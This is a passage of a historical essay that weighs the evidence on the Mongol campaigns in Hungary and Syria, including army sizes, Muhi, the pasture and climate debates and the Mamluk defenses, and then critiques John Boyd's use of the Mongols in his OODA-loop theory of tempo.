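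Estimates of the armies' sizes vary widely. Sebők gives Béla at most 20,000 to 25,000 men. In *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*, Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016) accept a figure of about 130,000 for the Mongols. National Geographic gives 100,000 horsemen for the whole western campaign. Güyük and Möngke had gone home in autumn 1240, presumably with their own troops, so the Mongol force should have been smaller by 1241.

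Even if 130,000 men had been divided equally among five routes, Batu would have had only 26,000 at Muhi. Juvaini reports that Shiban found the Hungarian army twice the size of the Mongol one. By that ratio, if Béla had 20,000 to 25,000 men, Batu had 10,000 to 12,500, hardly more than the 10,000 that Juvaini gives Shiban's vanguard alone. Szabó distrusts the claim that the Hungarians greatly outnumbered the Mongols, because Juvaini wanted to magnify the victory and Thomas of Spalato disliked Béla. He thinks the two sides may have been about equal.

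### The march to the Sajó

According to Thomas, the Hungarian leaders disagreed about how to fight. Some wanted to retreat into fortified places and let the enemy plunder, while others wanted to gather the army and frighten the Mongols off. Béla marched out to find the Mongols. Szabó sees some sense in retreating, because steppe raiders were slow and vulnerable on the way home with their loot. But the Mongols had come to conquer the country, so they might not have gone home.

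Muhi is about 150 km from Pest. If, as Sebők says, the army left on 31 March and reached the Sajó on 10 April, it averaged 15 km (9 miles) a day, a normal pace for a large army with wagons. Szabó thinks it camped by the river for several days, waiting for more troops. In that case it must have marched faster or left earlier.

The biography of Sübe'etei in the official history of the Yuan says that he planned to "lure" the king's army to the river. Pow and Laszlovszky accept this and think that Batu was waiting there with the main force. Such a plan required patience more than speed. However, Juvaini says that Shiban came back to Batu after a week. If he rode ahead on 12 March, he was back by about the 19th, well before Béla left Pest, so other Mongols must have drawn the king east. These could have been the small groups of skirmishers that Sebők says harassed the Hungarians on the road.

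Szabó infers from Béla's willingness to wait that he did not know other Mongol armies were surrounding his kingdom. But Rodna is about 300 km from Muhi, so a rider covering 100 km a day could have brought news of its fall by 3 April, eight days before the battle. Either nobody got through, or Béla heard the news and did not understand what it meant.

### The night and morning at Muhi

The battlefield's exact location is still uncertain because the rivers have shifted. Pow and Laszlovszky report that archaeologists have located the medieval village of Hídvég, whose name means "end of the bridge", between the present channels of the Sajó and the Hernád. People with metal detectors have found weapons west of the Sajó. The researchers can now place the fighting within an area of 25 to 30 square kilometers.

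The woods along the Sajó hid the Mongols. The bishop of Vác later told the emperor Frederick II that the Hungarians believed the armies were still five miles apart when the enemy surrounded their camp. The Hungarians got one late warning on the night of 10 April, when a Ruthenian (East Slavic) prisoner escaped from the Mongols and said the attack would come by morning.

Ugrin and the king's brother Kálmán went to the bridge, defeated the Mongols who had already crossed, and left a guard there. They then returned to camp, apparently believing they had dealt with the danger. The Mongols brought up seven catapults, drove off the guard and crossed. Another force forded the river elsewhere. A third, which Szabó says Sübe'etei led, found the lower stretch too difficult. In Sebők's account, it had to build rafts and did not arrive until about nine in the morning.

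The Mongols nearly lost the battle because of this delay. Batu's men fought without Sübe'etei for several hours, while the Hungarian knights broke out of the camp and inflicted heavy losses. According to the biography, Batu wanted to withdraw and Sübe'etei refused. Sübe'etei's fresh troops then helped break the Hungarians around midday.

The story of Batu's hesitation probably comes from people who disliked him. In a chapter of Nagy's collection *The Mongols in Central Europe* (2024), the historian Christopher Atwood compares three surviving Chinese versions of the biography and traces them to a lost Mongolian original. He dates the original to the reign of Güyük, Batu's hostile cousin, because it shows Batu accepting correction from his general. Juvaini's version makes heroes of Batu and Shiban. But Juvaini also calls the battle one of the Mongols' fiercest, so the crisis was probably real,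 even if the biography exaggerates Batu's hesitation and his general's steadiness.

### Were Legnica and Muhi coordinated?

Büntgen and Di Cosmo take the two victories, on 9 and 11 April, as proof that the Mongols could coordinate armies in a way unknown in Europe. New World Encyclopedia credits the plan to Sübe'etei and puts the forces "almost a thousand miles apart", but the battlefields are about 490 km (300 miles) apart in a straight line.

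That was still too far for the commanders to direct each other. If a messenger left Legnica on the evening of 9 April and could ride in a straight line, his news would have reached Batu as follows:

| Type of messenger | Distance per day | Travel time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay riding day and night | 345 km | 1.4 days | Early on 11 April |
| Relay riding twelve hours a day | 170 km | 2.9 days | 12 April |
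| One rider with soldiers' ponies | 100 km | 4.9 days | 14 April |

The Mongols had no relay stations in Poland or the Carpathians, so the last row is the most realistic. The rider was probably slower still, because he had to cross mountains and hostile country. If his route was a third longer, he arrived on about 16 April. Batu almost certainly attacked without knowing what had happened at Legnica.

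The commanders could not easily have chosen the dates in advance either. At 100 km a day, a message and its answer would have taken ten days, so Batu would have had to write by about 1 April, when Béla was just setting out. The day of each battle also depended on the enemy. Béla decided when to leave Pest, and Duke Henry II of Silesia had to assemble his Polish troops, miners, Templars and Teutonic Knights before he could fight. At Muhi, Sübe'etei arrived hours late from a crossing a few kilometers away on the same river, so it is unlikely that the commanders could have timed an attack across 490 km.

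A gap of two days is also less remarkable than it looks. If each battle had been equally likely to fall on any of the 50 days after 12 March, independently of the other, the chance of their falling within two days of each other would be about 10%. The Mongols fought many actions that spring, so the chance that some two of them would fall close together was higher still. Sibiu, for example, fell on the same day as the battle of Muhi, and hardly anyone cites that as a feat of timing.

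The dates do fit a looser plan, in which several armies attacked in the same season and kept their enemies apart. The two-day gap is weaker evidence for this plan than the Mongol accounts, which describe separate routes, and Julian's observation of the same method on the borders of Rus' in 1237. The commanders probably agreed on regions and a rough season before they parted, as Chinggis seems to have done at Otrar.

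### What the Polish army achieved

While Orda and Baidar were in Poland, its dukes could not help Béla, regardless of which day the fighting took place. HistoryNet says the two commanders removed a potential Hungarian ally. The duke of Krakow fled after Chmielnik, and Henry lost the largest army in the region at Legnica. But Poland was divided into five principalities, and it isn't clear that any of the dukes meant to send troops to Hungary.

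The campaign was neither easy nor especially fast. The Poles won an early fight, and the Mongols failed to take Wrocław. A Polish friar said the Mongols told him they had been about to flee at Legnica when the Polish lines collapsed. The army covered the 320 km from Chmielnik to Legnica in 22 days, or about 15 km (9 miles) a day, including stops at Krakow and Wrocław.

The columns in Transylvania did more direct harm to Béla. According to Sebők, Qadan defeated the army of the voivode, the king's governor there, on 31 March, at about the time the royal army left Pest. The voivode's troops could no longer join the king. Qadan's troops did not reach Muhi either. Böchek's men were still about 350 km away at Sibiu on the day of the battle, and Pow doubts that all the princes' armies could have met at the river.

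Orda and Baidar arrived later still. They passed quickly through Moravia in late April or May and left its fortified towns alone. Archaeologists have found Mongol arrowheads in what is now Slovakia, at Nitra and in the mining town of Banská Štiavnica, which suggests that part of the army moved through the mountains there and raided on the way. Their army came too late to fight Béla, but it strengthened the forces that held Hungary east of the Danube for the rest of the year.

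## Where pasture, climate, terrain and defenders slowed the Mongols

After the battle of Muhi in April 1241, the Mongols took about nine months to cross the Danube, about 160 km away. Hungarian troops guarded the fords and broke up the ice when winter came. The Mongols had already crossed wider rivers farther east, so the water alone doesn't explain the delay.

Natural conditions such as heat, mud or lack of grass can slow an army, and so can an opponent who has prepared for its arrival. A rough way to tell which cause mattered is to ask whether the army would have stopped even if nobody had opposed it. Historians have argued about this most over Syria and Hungary, which the Mongols overran and then left.

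### Water and grass in Syria

The Mongols conquered Syria in 1260 and again around the new year of 1300, and both times they took most of their army home in the spring. In 1260 they left about one tumen behind, which the Mamluks destroyed at ʿAyn Jalut that September. Smith argues that the army had to leave because Syria could not feed and water so many horses in one place through the summer.

His main example is Ghazan's army of 1299, with its 65,000 men and 325,000 ponies. At five US gallons of water per pony:

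325,000 × 5 gallons = 1.6 million gallons a day

Smith compares this with the flow of the main rivers, in millions of gallons a day:

| River and city | Rainy-season flood | Average | Dry season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quwaiq, at Aleppo | 167 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Orontes, at Homs | 89 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Barada and A'waj, at Damascus | 8.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

In flood, any of these rivers could water the whole army. In the dry season only the Orontes could, so the army would have had to stay near Homs or Hama. Smith's only dry-season figure was for Damascus, about half the average, and he assumed the other rivers fell by the same proportion.

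He then estimates how much grass the ponies could reach from the Orontes. The grazing land measured about 40 miles by 40, or 1,600 square miles. With the yield and daily ration from the forage formula:

1,600 × 640 acres × 534 lb = 547 million lb of grass

547 million lb ÷ (325,000 × 9.33 lb) = 180 days

Ghazan's army reached the Hama area on 20 December 1299, so the grass would have run out in mid-June. It would then have had to scatter in the hottest months, with some units at Aleppo and others at Damascus, or go back across the Euphrates.

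Six months is only a rough estimate. The grass would have lasted three months if the ponies had wasted half of it, and ten months if the men had brought three ponies each.

The river figures are more doubtful. An average of 7.1 million gallons a day is only about 0.3 cubic meters a second, which would make the largest river in western Syria little more than a brook. Smith's figures seem much too low. If they are, the army could have found enough water elsewhere too, and his reason for keeping the army beside the Orontes is weaker.

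The Mongols gave similar reasons for leaving. Hülegü wrote to Louis IX of France that his army had used up most of the grass and food in Syria, and that his people customarily moved to the mountains in hot weather. Hülegü had just lost a tumen and may well have preferred to blame the grass, but Rashid al-Din also says that Ghazan left in 1300 because summer was coming. The Armenian writer Het'um, an ally of the Mongols, blamed an attack from Central Asia instead. Smith distrusts him because he gave a similar excuse for the failure of 1303, naming an enemy who had been dead for more than a year.

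Some historians think Hülegü left in 1260 because the Great Khan Möngke had died. Pow finds no sign that Hülegü returned to Mongolia for the election or planned to.

### Was it the grass or the Mamluks?

Amitai-Preiss accepts that the Mongols needed about five horses per man, but he thinks Syria could have fed the horses. Besides wild grass, they could eat captured grain, such as the stores people left behind when they fled Aleppo in 1281, and they could graze in farmers' fields and on the pastures of local nomads. The Mongols hardly used the grazing in Lebanon, on the coast or in the Jordan valley. They usually came in winter, when the rivers were full. They also invaded four times between 1281 and 1303, which would make little sense if they knew the country could not support them.

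He credits the Mamluks instead. Baybars trained and enlarged the army, put the fortresses in order and usually led the troops himself. The Mamluks believed they were fighting for their religion, their kingdom and their lives, while the Mongols of Iran had several other enemies to think about, the most dangerous being the Golden Horde.

Smith agrees that most of these things were necessary but denies that they were enough. He agrees that Syria as a whole had plenty of pasture. In 1949 its livestock needed as much grazing as eight million sheep, and Ghazan's ponies would have needed as much as 1.6 million sheep. But the Mongols could not spread out over the whole country while a Mamluk army might attack them. Smith thinks they kept coming back because they hoped to destroy that army, after which a small garrison could have held Syria. He asks why Ghazan's army left after winning if it could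 have stayed.

Amitai-Preiss and Smith also disagree about the Turkmen, nomads who fled from the Mongols into Syria with their herds. Amitai-Preiss takes their arrival as proof that Inner Asian-style herding was possible there. Smith replies that as many as 40,000 households came but added little to the Mamluk army, and he infers that they probably could not keep enough horses. His inference is weak, because the Mamluks may have had other reasons not to rely on them.

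The two explanations fit together better than this exchange suggests, because pasture limited how many men the Mongols could leave in Syria, and the growth of the Mamluk army under Baybars raised the number they needed. By Smith's figures, the land near the Orontes could have fed about 32,000 men with five ponies each all year round. A garrison of that size would probably have been safe in 1250, when the Mamluks had some 10,000 cavalry. Under Baybars the Mamluk army grew to perhaps 30,000, so the same garrison would have had almost no advantage in numbers. The Mongols lost to a Mamluk army of roughly equal size at Homs in 1281.

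The Golden Horde made it hard to bring that many men. The Mongols thought they needed six tumens to beat the Mamluks, and the five or six based in Azerbaijan were the most useful for this. But at least four of these had to be ready for an attack from the north, like the one in 1262–1263. Ghazan could bring a much larger army in 1299 because the Golden Horde was busy with a civil war.

### How the Mamluks gained time

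Baybars could not slow the Mongols' march, but he set up a mounted post, a pigeon post and a chain of fire and smoke signals so that he could learn of an attack sooner and respond faster. The beacons could send only messages agreed in advance, such as a warning that the enemy had crossed the Euphrates, while riders and pigeons could bring details.

A rough calculation shows how much this helped. The fort of al-Bira, on the Euphrates frontier, is about 1,000 km from Cairo and 420 km from Damascus in a straight line, and Cairo is about 610 km from Damascus. Suppose that both armies march 25 km a day and that the Mamluks leave Cairo as soon as they hear that the Mongols have passed al-Bira. The Mongols reach Damascus on day 17:

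| How the news travels | News reaches Cairo | Mamluks reach Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| One rider, 100 km a day | Day 10 | Day 34 |
| Relay riding twelve hours a day, 170 km | Day 6 | Day 30 |
| Relay riding day and night, 345 km | Day 3 | Day 27 |
| Beacons, in a single night | Day 1 | Day 25 |

Beacons save nine days compared with a single rider, but the army still arrives eight days late. To defend Damascus, the Mamluks had to hear of an attack before it reached the frontier, or already have troops in Syria. Baybars tried to do both, keeping spies in Mongol territory and taking his army from Egypt into Syria almost every year. According to Amitai-Preiss, the Mamluks mobilized on a large scale at the slightest hint of even a raid. This must have been expensive, but it removed most of the delay between hearing the news and acting on it.

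Intelligence about the Mongols could also be misleading. In 1261 Baybars sent or allowed a newly installed caliph to invade Iraq with only 400 men. Smith suggests that spies had found no Mongols there because the Mongols were away on their summer pastures. They came back in the autumn, and 5,000 of them destroyed the caliph's force.

Once the Mamluks understood this yearly movement, they attacked the Crusaders and the Armenians in spring and summer, when most of the Mongols were far away in the highlands. The Mamluks also tried to keep the Mongols from wintering near the frontier. An invading army could go around the forts of al-Bira and al-Rahba, but raiders from the forts could threaten the families and slow flocks that a nomad army needed if it was to settle nearby. The Mongols besieged the forts several times and failed. Smith thinks this was because both sides had emptied the borderlands,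 so the Mongols lacked local people to drive ahead of them in the assault.

The Mamluks also sent men to burn the grass in northern Iraq and south-eastern Anatolia. If they burned it in autumn, the Mongols' herds had to wait in the hills for new grass, at the risk of snow. The Mamluks tried to delay invasions this way in 1262 and 1272, but it isn't clear that it ever worked. Amitai-Preiss notes that they burned only the frontier and the Mongol side of it, so an army that got through found the farmland of Syria intact.

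Preparation also reduced the value of speed in battle. Smith uses a Mamluk archery manual to compare shooting at a gallop with shooting from a standing horse. A galloping archer needed about four seconds and 44 yards between shots, and had to come within some 30 yards to shoot straight. From a standing horse, the best Mamluks could shoot three arrows in a second and a half and hit a target 75 yards away, so they could wait for the Mongols to come to them. But not all Mamluks were this well trained, and preparation did not guarantee success. In 1299 the Mamluks lost to Ghazan's army even though they surprised it while its horses were at pasture.

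### Could Hungary feed the Mongols' horses?

In Hungary too, the Mongols left in spring. They crossed the frozen Danube in January or February 1242, spent about two months plundering the west of the country and then withdrew through Serbia and Bulgaria. There is no Mongol account of why they withdrew.

In 1972 the historian Denis Sinor argued that the Great Hungarian Plain was too small for a nomad army. He divided its area by the land one horse needs in a year, then by the number of horses per man. As Laszlovszky and colleagues note, he later revised the calculation. The last row of the table uses his later area, but with Smith's figures for the pony's appetite and the yield of grass:

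| Estimate | Pasture | Acres per horse | Horses per man | Men supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinor, 1972 | 100,000 km² | 120 | 3 | 68,640 |
| Sinor, 1999 | 42,000 km² | 25 | 5 | 83,027 |
| With Smith's figures | 42,000 km² | 6.4 | 5 | About 325,000 |

Sinor's first figure for the land each horse needed came from American horse breeders, who kept much larger animals. It is almost nineteen times what a pony would need on good Inner Asian pasture. Both his estimates of the army the plain could support are below the 130,000 men that some historians attribute to the Mongols, but with Smith's figures the plain could have supported an army more than twice that size. Even if the Mongols also brought large flocks, Sinor's calculation can't show that they ran out of grass.

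Joseph Fletcher, another historian of Inner Asia, objected in 1986 that the Mongols did not choose their wars by such calculations. They campaigned on horseback through the rice fields of southern China and Vietnam. These campaigns show that poor pasture didn't stop the Mongols from invading, but not that they could stay, and they never held Vietnam.

### Tree rings and mud

Büntgen and Di Cosmo proposed the weather of particular years as an explanation instead of Sinor's fixed limit. Tree rings from the Romanian Carpathians and the Austrian Alps indicate four warm summers from 1238 to 1241, followed by sharp cooling in 1242. A separate reconstruction of summer moisture shows that most of Europe was unusually dry in 1241 and parts of central Europe were very wet in 1242.

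Büntgen and Di Cosmo connect this with the chronicles. The hard winter of 1241–1242 froze the Danube and let the Mongols cross. Then the snow melted, and much of the low ground turned to marsh. Horses already weak from the winter found less to eat, and the army could not move freely or bring up its siege engines. Master Roger says the Mongols could not take Székesfehérvár because the snow and ice around it were about to melt. At Trogir, on the Croatian coast, deep mud stopped them from reaching the walls. War and bad weather also ruined the harvest, so there was less food to seize. Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest the army chose its southern route home to reach higher and drier ground.

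The study's own data weaken its argument in two ways. First, the tree-ring reconstructions describe summers, but the Mongols had left by the end of spring, so the evidence for a muddy spring comes from the chronicles and knowledge of Hungarian soils. Second, the wet area in 1242 covered southern Poland, the Czech lands, western Slovakia, eastern Austria and north-western Hungary. The lands to the south and east were drier, including most of the Great Plain, where the Mongols had spent 1241. The rain could have hampered them in the west, but it is poor evidence that their main pastures failed.

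### The rebuttal and the reply

A year later, a mostly Hungarian group, Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017), argued in reply in *Climate of doubt* that a wet spring would have helped the Mongols, because drought is the main danger to grass and crops on the plain. From 1921 to 2010, four important Hungarian crops yielded more in years with more rain between March and August.

They also cite later counts of animals. In 1861, six settlements on about 1% of the plain had 15,190 horses, 245,340 sheep, 30,593 cattle and 26,100 pigs. By Smith's ratio of five sheep to one pony, the horses and sheep alone ate as much as 64,000 ponies, more than a full tumen would have brought. These settlements may have had better pasture than most, but the whole plain was about a hundred times larger. After the invasion, King Béla told the pope that the Mongols could settle their families and animals "marvellously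 well here".

Pinke and colleagues have simpler explanations for the failed sieges than bad weather. Marshes always surrounded Székesfehérvár, which is why people had built a fortress there. Trogir stands on an island surrounded by a channel of sea water. At Esztergom and Pannonhalma, the sources credit the defenders and do not mention mud. The famine could also have happened without bad weather, because farmers had fled their fields for two growing seasons and the Mongols had taken their draft animals.

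Their best evidence is the long wait at the Danube. Béla wrote that his men had held the river for ten months. The summer of 1241 was dry, and in dry summers and autumns a horse could wade across at the fords, yet the Mongols did not cross until the river froze.

Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2017), in *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’*, reject all of this. They say Béla's letter, which they date to 1250, describes Hungary in normal conditions, not in the spring of 1242. They say the modern crop figures are anachronistic because Hungarians have drained much of the land since the eighteenth century. They accuse their critics of confusing what the country could produce with what an army could do there, since mud could slow the Mongols even where grass grew well. In their view, the weather explains why the west suffered less than the plain. They add that if marshes normally protected Székesfehérvár, this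 confirms that marshes hindered the Mongols.

They are right about the crop figures, and mud may well have made the sieges of 1242 harder. But they offer no new evidence that the horses went hungry, and they don't address the nine-month delay on the Danube. The west could also have suffered little damage because the Mongols spent only about two months there.

More recent work has not strengthened the theory. Yue and colleagues, including Büntgen, observe that the retreat of 1242 came in a wet period, while the earlier conquests came in dry ones. Rain that helped the herds in Mongolia could still have done harm on a marshy plain, but showing this would require evidence of how the grass grew in Hungary in 1242, and Yue and colleagues did not test that.

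### The khan's death and other explanations

The traditional explanation, which goes back to Carpini, is that the army left Hungary because the Great Khan Ögedei had died in December 1241. Pow doubts that the news could have reached it in under four months. Friars and merchants commonly needed five or six months to cross the steppe. Even Charles XII of Sweden, riding across Europe in 1714, covered only about 100 km a day for sixteen days, and his legs were so swollen at the end that someone had to cut off his boots.

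But travelers are a poor guide to the speed of a letter. If a letter reached the Volga in four weeks, a cautious estimate for the yam, and covered the remaining 2,200 km at 100 km a day, it would have arrived after about seven weeks. Batu could then have had the news in February, if someone sent it at once and winter did not delay it.

Pow has better arguments that don't depend on the speed of the post. Rashid al-Din, in a passage that goes back to a Mongolian text, says that Batu had not heard of Ögedei's death when he turned back. His widows were struggling for power, so the court may not have sent word immediately. Batu didn't hurry home either. He went through Bulgaria, reached the Volga only at the end of 1243 and never attended the election. Other Mongol armies kept fighting without a Great Khan. They attacked Song China in 1242 and 1245, beat the Seljuks of Anatolia in 1243 and entered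 Syria in 1244.

Other historians think the Mongols never meant to stay. They may have come to punish the Cumans and the king who had sheltered them, or to weaken Hungary before a later conquest. But Master Roger describes Mongol officials who governed groups of villages and protected the harvest, which suggests that the Mongols did plan to stay, though they could have changed their minds later.

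Laszlovszky and colleagues prefer a combination of causes for the withdrawal, and give Hungarian resistance more weight than earlier historians did. By early 1242 the Mongols had failed to catch Béla, who had fled to the Adriatic, and they could not take the strongest places in the west or in Dalmatia. In a letter to Rome that winter, the defenders of western Hungary asked for help but said they were confident that they could hold out. The Mongols seem most likely to have left to cut their losses, and perhaps also because their horses were tired and the ground was wet, but this is still a guess about what Batu and his generals were thinking.

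### Heat, forests, rice fields and walls

Other campaigns give clearer examples of what nature and opponents could each do. The last column applies the test of whether the Mongols would have had the same trouble without an opponent:

| Date and place | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1241, Pereg in eastern Hungary | People from seventy villages held out for a week behind a moat | Preparation |
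| 1244, Syria | Summer heat damaged the horses' hooves, and the army withdrew | Nature |
| 1257–1288, Vietnam | Three invasions ended in withdrawal after heat, disease and the evacuation of the capital | Both |
| 1268–1273, Xiangyang in Song China | A fortified river city withstood a siege for five years | Preparation |
| 1277, Anatolia | Abaqa, Hülegü's son, arrived in summer and gave up the idea of invading Syria | Nature |

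In Abaqa's case, one writer of the time blamed the season and another said most of his horses had died. Amitai-Preiss suspects some exaggeration but thinks a forced march in the heat had left the horses in poor condition.

The Mongols could avoid the heat by campaigning in winter, but a defended river or town was harder to plan for. They could not know how long the defenders would hold out, and they had to keep feeding their horses while they waited.

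Forests and mountains helped people who had time to reach them. In the dense woods of south-western Hungary and the hills of what is now northern Slovakia, the Mongols mostly kept to the main roads, and archaeologists find much less destruction than on the open plain. Pow (2012), in *Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls*, compared sieges from Russia to Korea and found that stone fortresses and those on strong natural sites held out best. The earth banks that villagers quickly built around their churches on the plain all seem to have fallen. But even these could delay the attackers, who had to besiege at least five strongholds between the towns of Oradea and Cenad, about 150 km apart.

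The Song fortresses, unlike the garrisons of Khwarazm, had a large state behind them that could use the time they gained. The Mongols did not complete their conquest of the Song until 1279, more than thirty years after the attacks of the 1240s.

The Hungarians built between 147 and 172 new castles from 1242 to 1300. Most stood near the borders with Austria and Bohemia, so the Mongols can't have been the only reason for building them. When the Mongols invaded again in 1285, they met much more effective resistance, and they lost many men to hunger, disease and bad weather while retreating.

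## The Mongols in modern theories of maneuver and tempo

Military writers took up the Mongols in the 1920s, while working out how armies should use tanks. The British officer B. H. Liddell Hart wrote an article on Chinggis Khan and Sübe'etei in 1924 and another, "Medieval Cavalry and Modern Tanks", in 1925. He opened his book *Great Captains Unveiled* (1927) with the two Mongols. A reviewer in The Spectator ("Mighty Men at Arms", 1927) called them "two amazing, if almost unknown, figures". Fifty years later John Boyd, the American pilot who devised the OODA loop, used the Mongols as evidence for a theory of tempo that has shaped US military doctrine since the 1980s.

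### How the example reached Boyd

Boyd also came to the Mongols through his interest in tanks. Fournier explains in *Boyd and the Past* (2013), a US Army staff-college monograph, that Boyd was working on the A-10, an aircraft for attacking tanks, and wanted to know how tanks moved in battle. He read Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller, another British advocate of armored warfare, then worked backward through history to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. Liddell Hart and Fuller had studied the Mongols while developing their own theories of maneuver, so Boyd's agreement with them is not independent support.

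Fournier also counts the Soviet commander Mikhail Tukhachevsky among the followers of Mongol methods, but cites no Soviet text. In the 1930s Tukhachevsky helped develop "deep operations", in which tanks and aircraft would strike far behind the front while other troops broke through it. This slightly resembles Mongol columns riding past one town to attack another, but Soviet theorists had closer models in the First World War and the cavalry campaigns of the Russian Civil War. Unless someone finds references to the Mongols in their writings, it is safer to call the link a later comparison.

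### The four steps of the loop

Boyd's theory began with air combat over Korea. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of transcripts and commentary, he credited American success partly to good training and a clear view from the cockpit. The American F-86 could also switch from one maneuver to another faster than the Soviet-built MiG-15. Boyd called these switches "fast transients" and came to think they mattered more than top speed.

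He later generalized this into a loop with four steps:

- Observation: A person or organization takes in events, outside information and the results of its own earlier actions.
- Orientation: It interprets them in the light of culture, inherited traits, past experience and new information.
- Decision: It chooses a course of action, which Boyd labeled a "hypothesis".
- Action: It carries out the decision, which tests the hypothesis.

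Boyd's full diagram, which he drew only in 1995, connects the steps in more ways than a simple circle would. Feedback runs from both decision and action to observation. Arrows also run from orientation straight to observation, because what people already believe affects what they notice, and straight to action, because trained people often act without stopping to decide. A line of Mongol archers that shot and wheeled away, for example, did not need to make a new decision each time.

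Orientation is therefore the most important step. A commander who misreads the situation will choose badly however quickly he decides, and he may look for the wrong things afterward.

In his briefing slides, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd argues that a side should get "inside" its opponent's loop by changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand and answer it. The opponent then not only responds late but also overreacts or underreacts to what he sees, and his forces fall into "confusion and disorder".

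An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an attacker can march on either of two towns and reconsiders every two days. The defender sends troops to whichever town the attacker was threatening at the last report. The chance that they go to the right one is:

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) ÷ 2

Here p is the chance that the attacker switches towns each time he reconsiders, and n is the number of times he reconsiders before the defender's troops act.

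| Chance of switching | Right town if the defender takes 2 days | Right town if the defender takes 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A slow defender may arrive late but still goes to the right place if the attacker never changes targets. If the attacker sometimes switches, each extra day of delay makes the defender's information less useful. When the chance of switching is 50%, the last report is worthless, and responding in two days instead of six no longer helps the defender choose where to go.

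So far the model accounts only for mistakes. For an army to collapse, its mistakes have to build on one another. Troops who march to the wrong town start their next move from the wrong place, and they may stop trusting their orders. Brown and Osinga describe this as an error that grows through feedback, so that a small early advantage can be enough to cause collapse if the opponent never has a chance to recover.

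### What Boyd made of the Khwarazm campaign

Boyd's main Mongol example was the invasion of Khwarazm in 1219–1220. He credited the Mongols with better mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership, and with using terror and propaganda to break their enemies' will. In his slides, he asked why the Mongols, though outnumbered, could spread out so widely "without being defeated separately or in detail".

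Boyd's answer was tempo. He told Marine officers in a talk that a side can safely disperse if it operates faster than its enemy, while a slower side has to stay together or the enemy will tear it apart. He thought the German general Rommel beat the British in North Africa the same way. The talk was part of a series he gave at Quantico, Virginia, between 25 April and 3 May 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. The recordings are the best evidence of how he used the Mongols in his argument.

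Much of what he told the Marines about Khwarazm is doubtful. He put 100,000 Mongols on a front more than 500 miles wide, but Jand and Khujand, the outermost targets in the better accounts, were only about 370 miles apart. His map also shows a column under Jebe, as some popular histories do. Jochi probably took Jand after Samarkand fell, so the columns were not all advancing at the same time.

The Mongols may not have been outnumbered either, because modern estimates of the sultan's army vary tenfold. Other Mongol forces lost when they fought on their own, at Parwan in 1221 and against the Volga Bulgars in 1223.

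Tempo also does not explain why the scattered columns survived. The small force on the upper Syr Darya was safe because the garrison of Samarkand stayed behind its walls, which the sultan had planned before the columns separated. If fear of the Mongols led to that plan, Boyd was right that morale mattered, but the Mongols did not need a faster decision cycle to benefit from that fear.

### Speed, tempo and unpredictability

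Absolute speed is the easiest of the three to measure. The Mongol armies covered 14 to 17 miles a day, which is slower than their reputation suggests. Fournier, by contrast, describes them crossing large stretches of country "seemingly overnight". Boyd's theory doesn't depend on such claims, because an army can march slowly and still change its plans faster than its enemy.

The Kalka is the best Mongol example of higher tempo, since Sübe'etei could commit his army while the princes were still deciding separately what to do. Hungary in 1241 fits less well. King Béla was slow to summon his army, but the Mongols spent much of that winter busy elsewhere or waiting beyond the mountains, so they weren't confusing him with a series of quick moves. He lost control of his response only at the battle.

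Unpredictability is easier to find in the Mongol campaigns. Boyd borrowed from Liddell Hart the idea of advancing on a line that threatens two objectives, so that the enemy has to defend both. Liddell Hart called this deception, but Boyd preferred "ambiguity", because the attacker wants the enemy to see both threats. Chinggis was in this position at Nur, about equally far from Bukhara and Samarkand, and he needed no unusual speed to leave both cities unsure which he would attack.

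But the Mongols became easier to predict as their enemies learned their habits. By 1241 Béla could recognize their bait, and the Mamluks later planned wars around the Mongols' summer absences. In Boyd's terms, both had improved their orientation. A ruler's better understanding did not always help his army, however, since Archbishop Ugrin took the bait anyway.

### Did Boyd find the pattern or put it there?

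Fournier thinks Boyd already had his theory when he turned to the past and "went searching for proof". Boyd's bibliography on the Mongols consists mostly of modern books, and Fournier doubts that he used original sources for ancient battles either. Boyd also read history backward, which may have made the problem worse. Grant Hammond, who introduces Boyd's *Discourse*, says this method emphasized continuity over change. A reader who starts with tanks and then looks for something similar in the thirteenth century is likely to notice the fast columns and overlook the ox-wagons.

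Fournier nevertheless defends this use of history with a distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist. A single undisputed case can prove that something is possible, but a general doctrine needs support from many cases examined in detail. By that standard, Mongol campaigns can show that scattered columns sometimes win, but not that tempo was the reason or that other armies should copy the Mongols.

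Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) is the best-known attack on Boyd's history. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Robinson argues that Boyd's research was flawed, his conclusions were poor and American "maneuver warfare" was in practice attrition. The book's publisher, Exisle, adds that Boyd relied on German veterans who had fabricated evidence to hide their part in Nazi war crimes. Exisle also quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who says that Boyd and his allies had "a deeply flawed understanding of history".

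The charge about the German veterans affects the Mongol case only indirectly. Boyd formed his idea of successful war partly from German campaigns and then looked for it in earlier ones, including the Mongols'.

Boyd's classification of the Mongols is a more direct problem. He divided war into attrition, maneuver and moral conflict, and listed the Mongols under the last two. But the campaign of 1219–1220 was largely a series of sieges, including long ones at Otrar and Khujand. Boyd told the Marines that the Mongols drove captives ahead of them against city walls. He treated this as terror, but it was also a way to wear down a garrison while captives took the losses instead of Mongol soldiers.

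Fournier, drawing on the historian Timothy May, makes the related objection that the Mongols aimed to annihilate the opposing army, while modern writers on maneuver often hope to bypass it and paralyze its command. The Mongols' long pursuits after their victories support May's view and suggest that confusing the enemy was not enough.

Boyd was more cautious about terror than his slides suggest. When an officer asked how Americans might use it, Boyd warned that it could strengthen the enemy's resolve and unite people against the side that used it. He added that Americans would alienate others if they acted against their professed values, and that modern communications would spread the news.

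### The defense of Boyd

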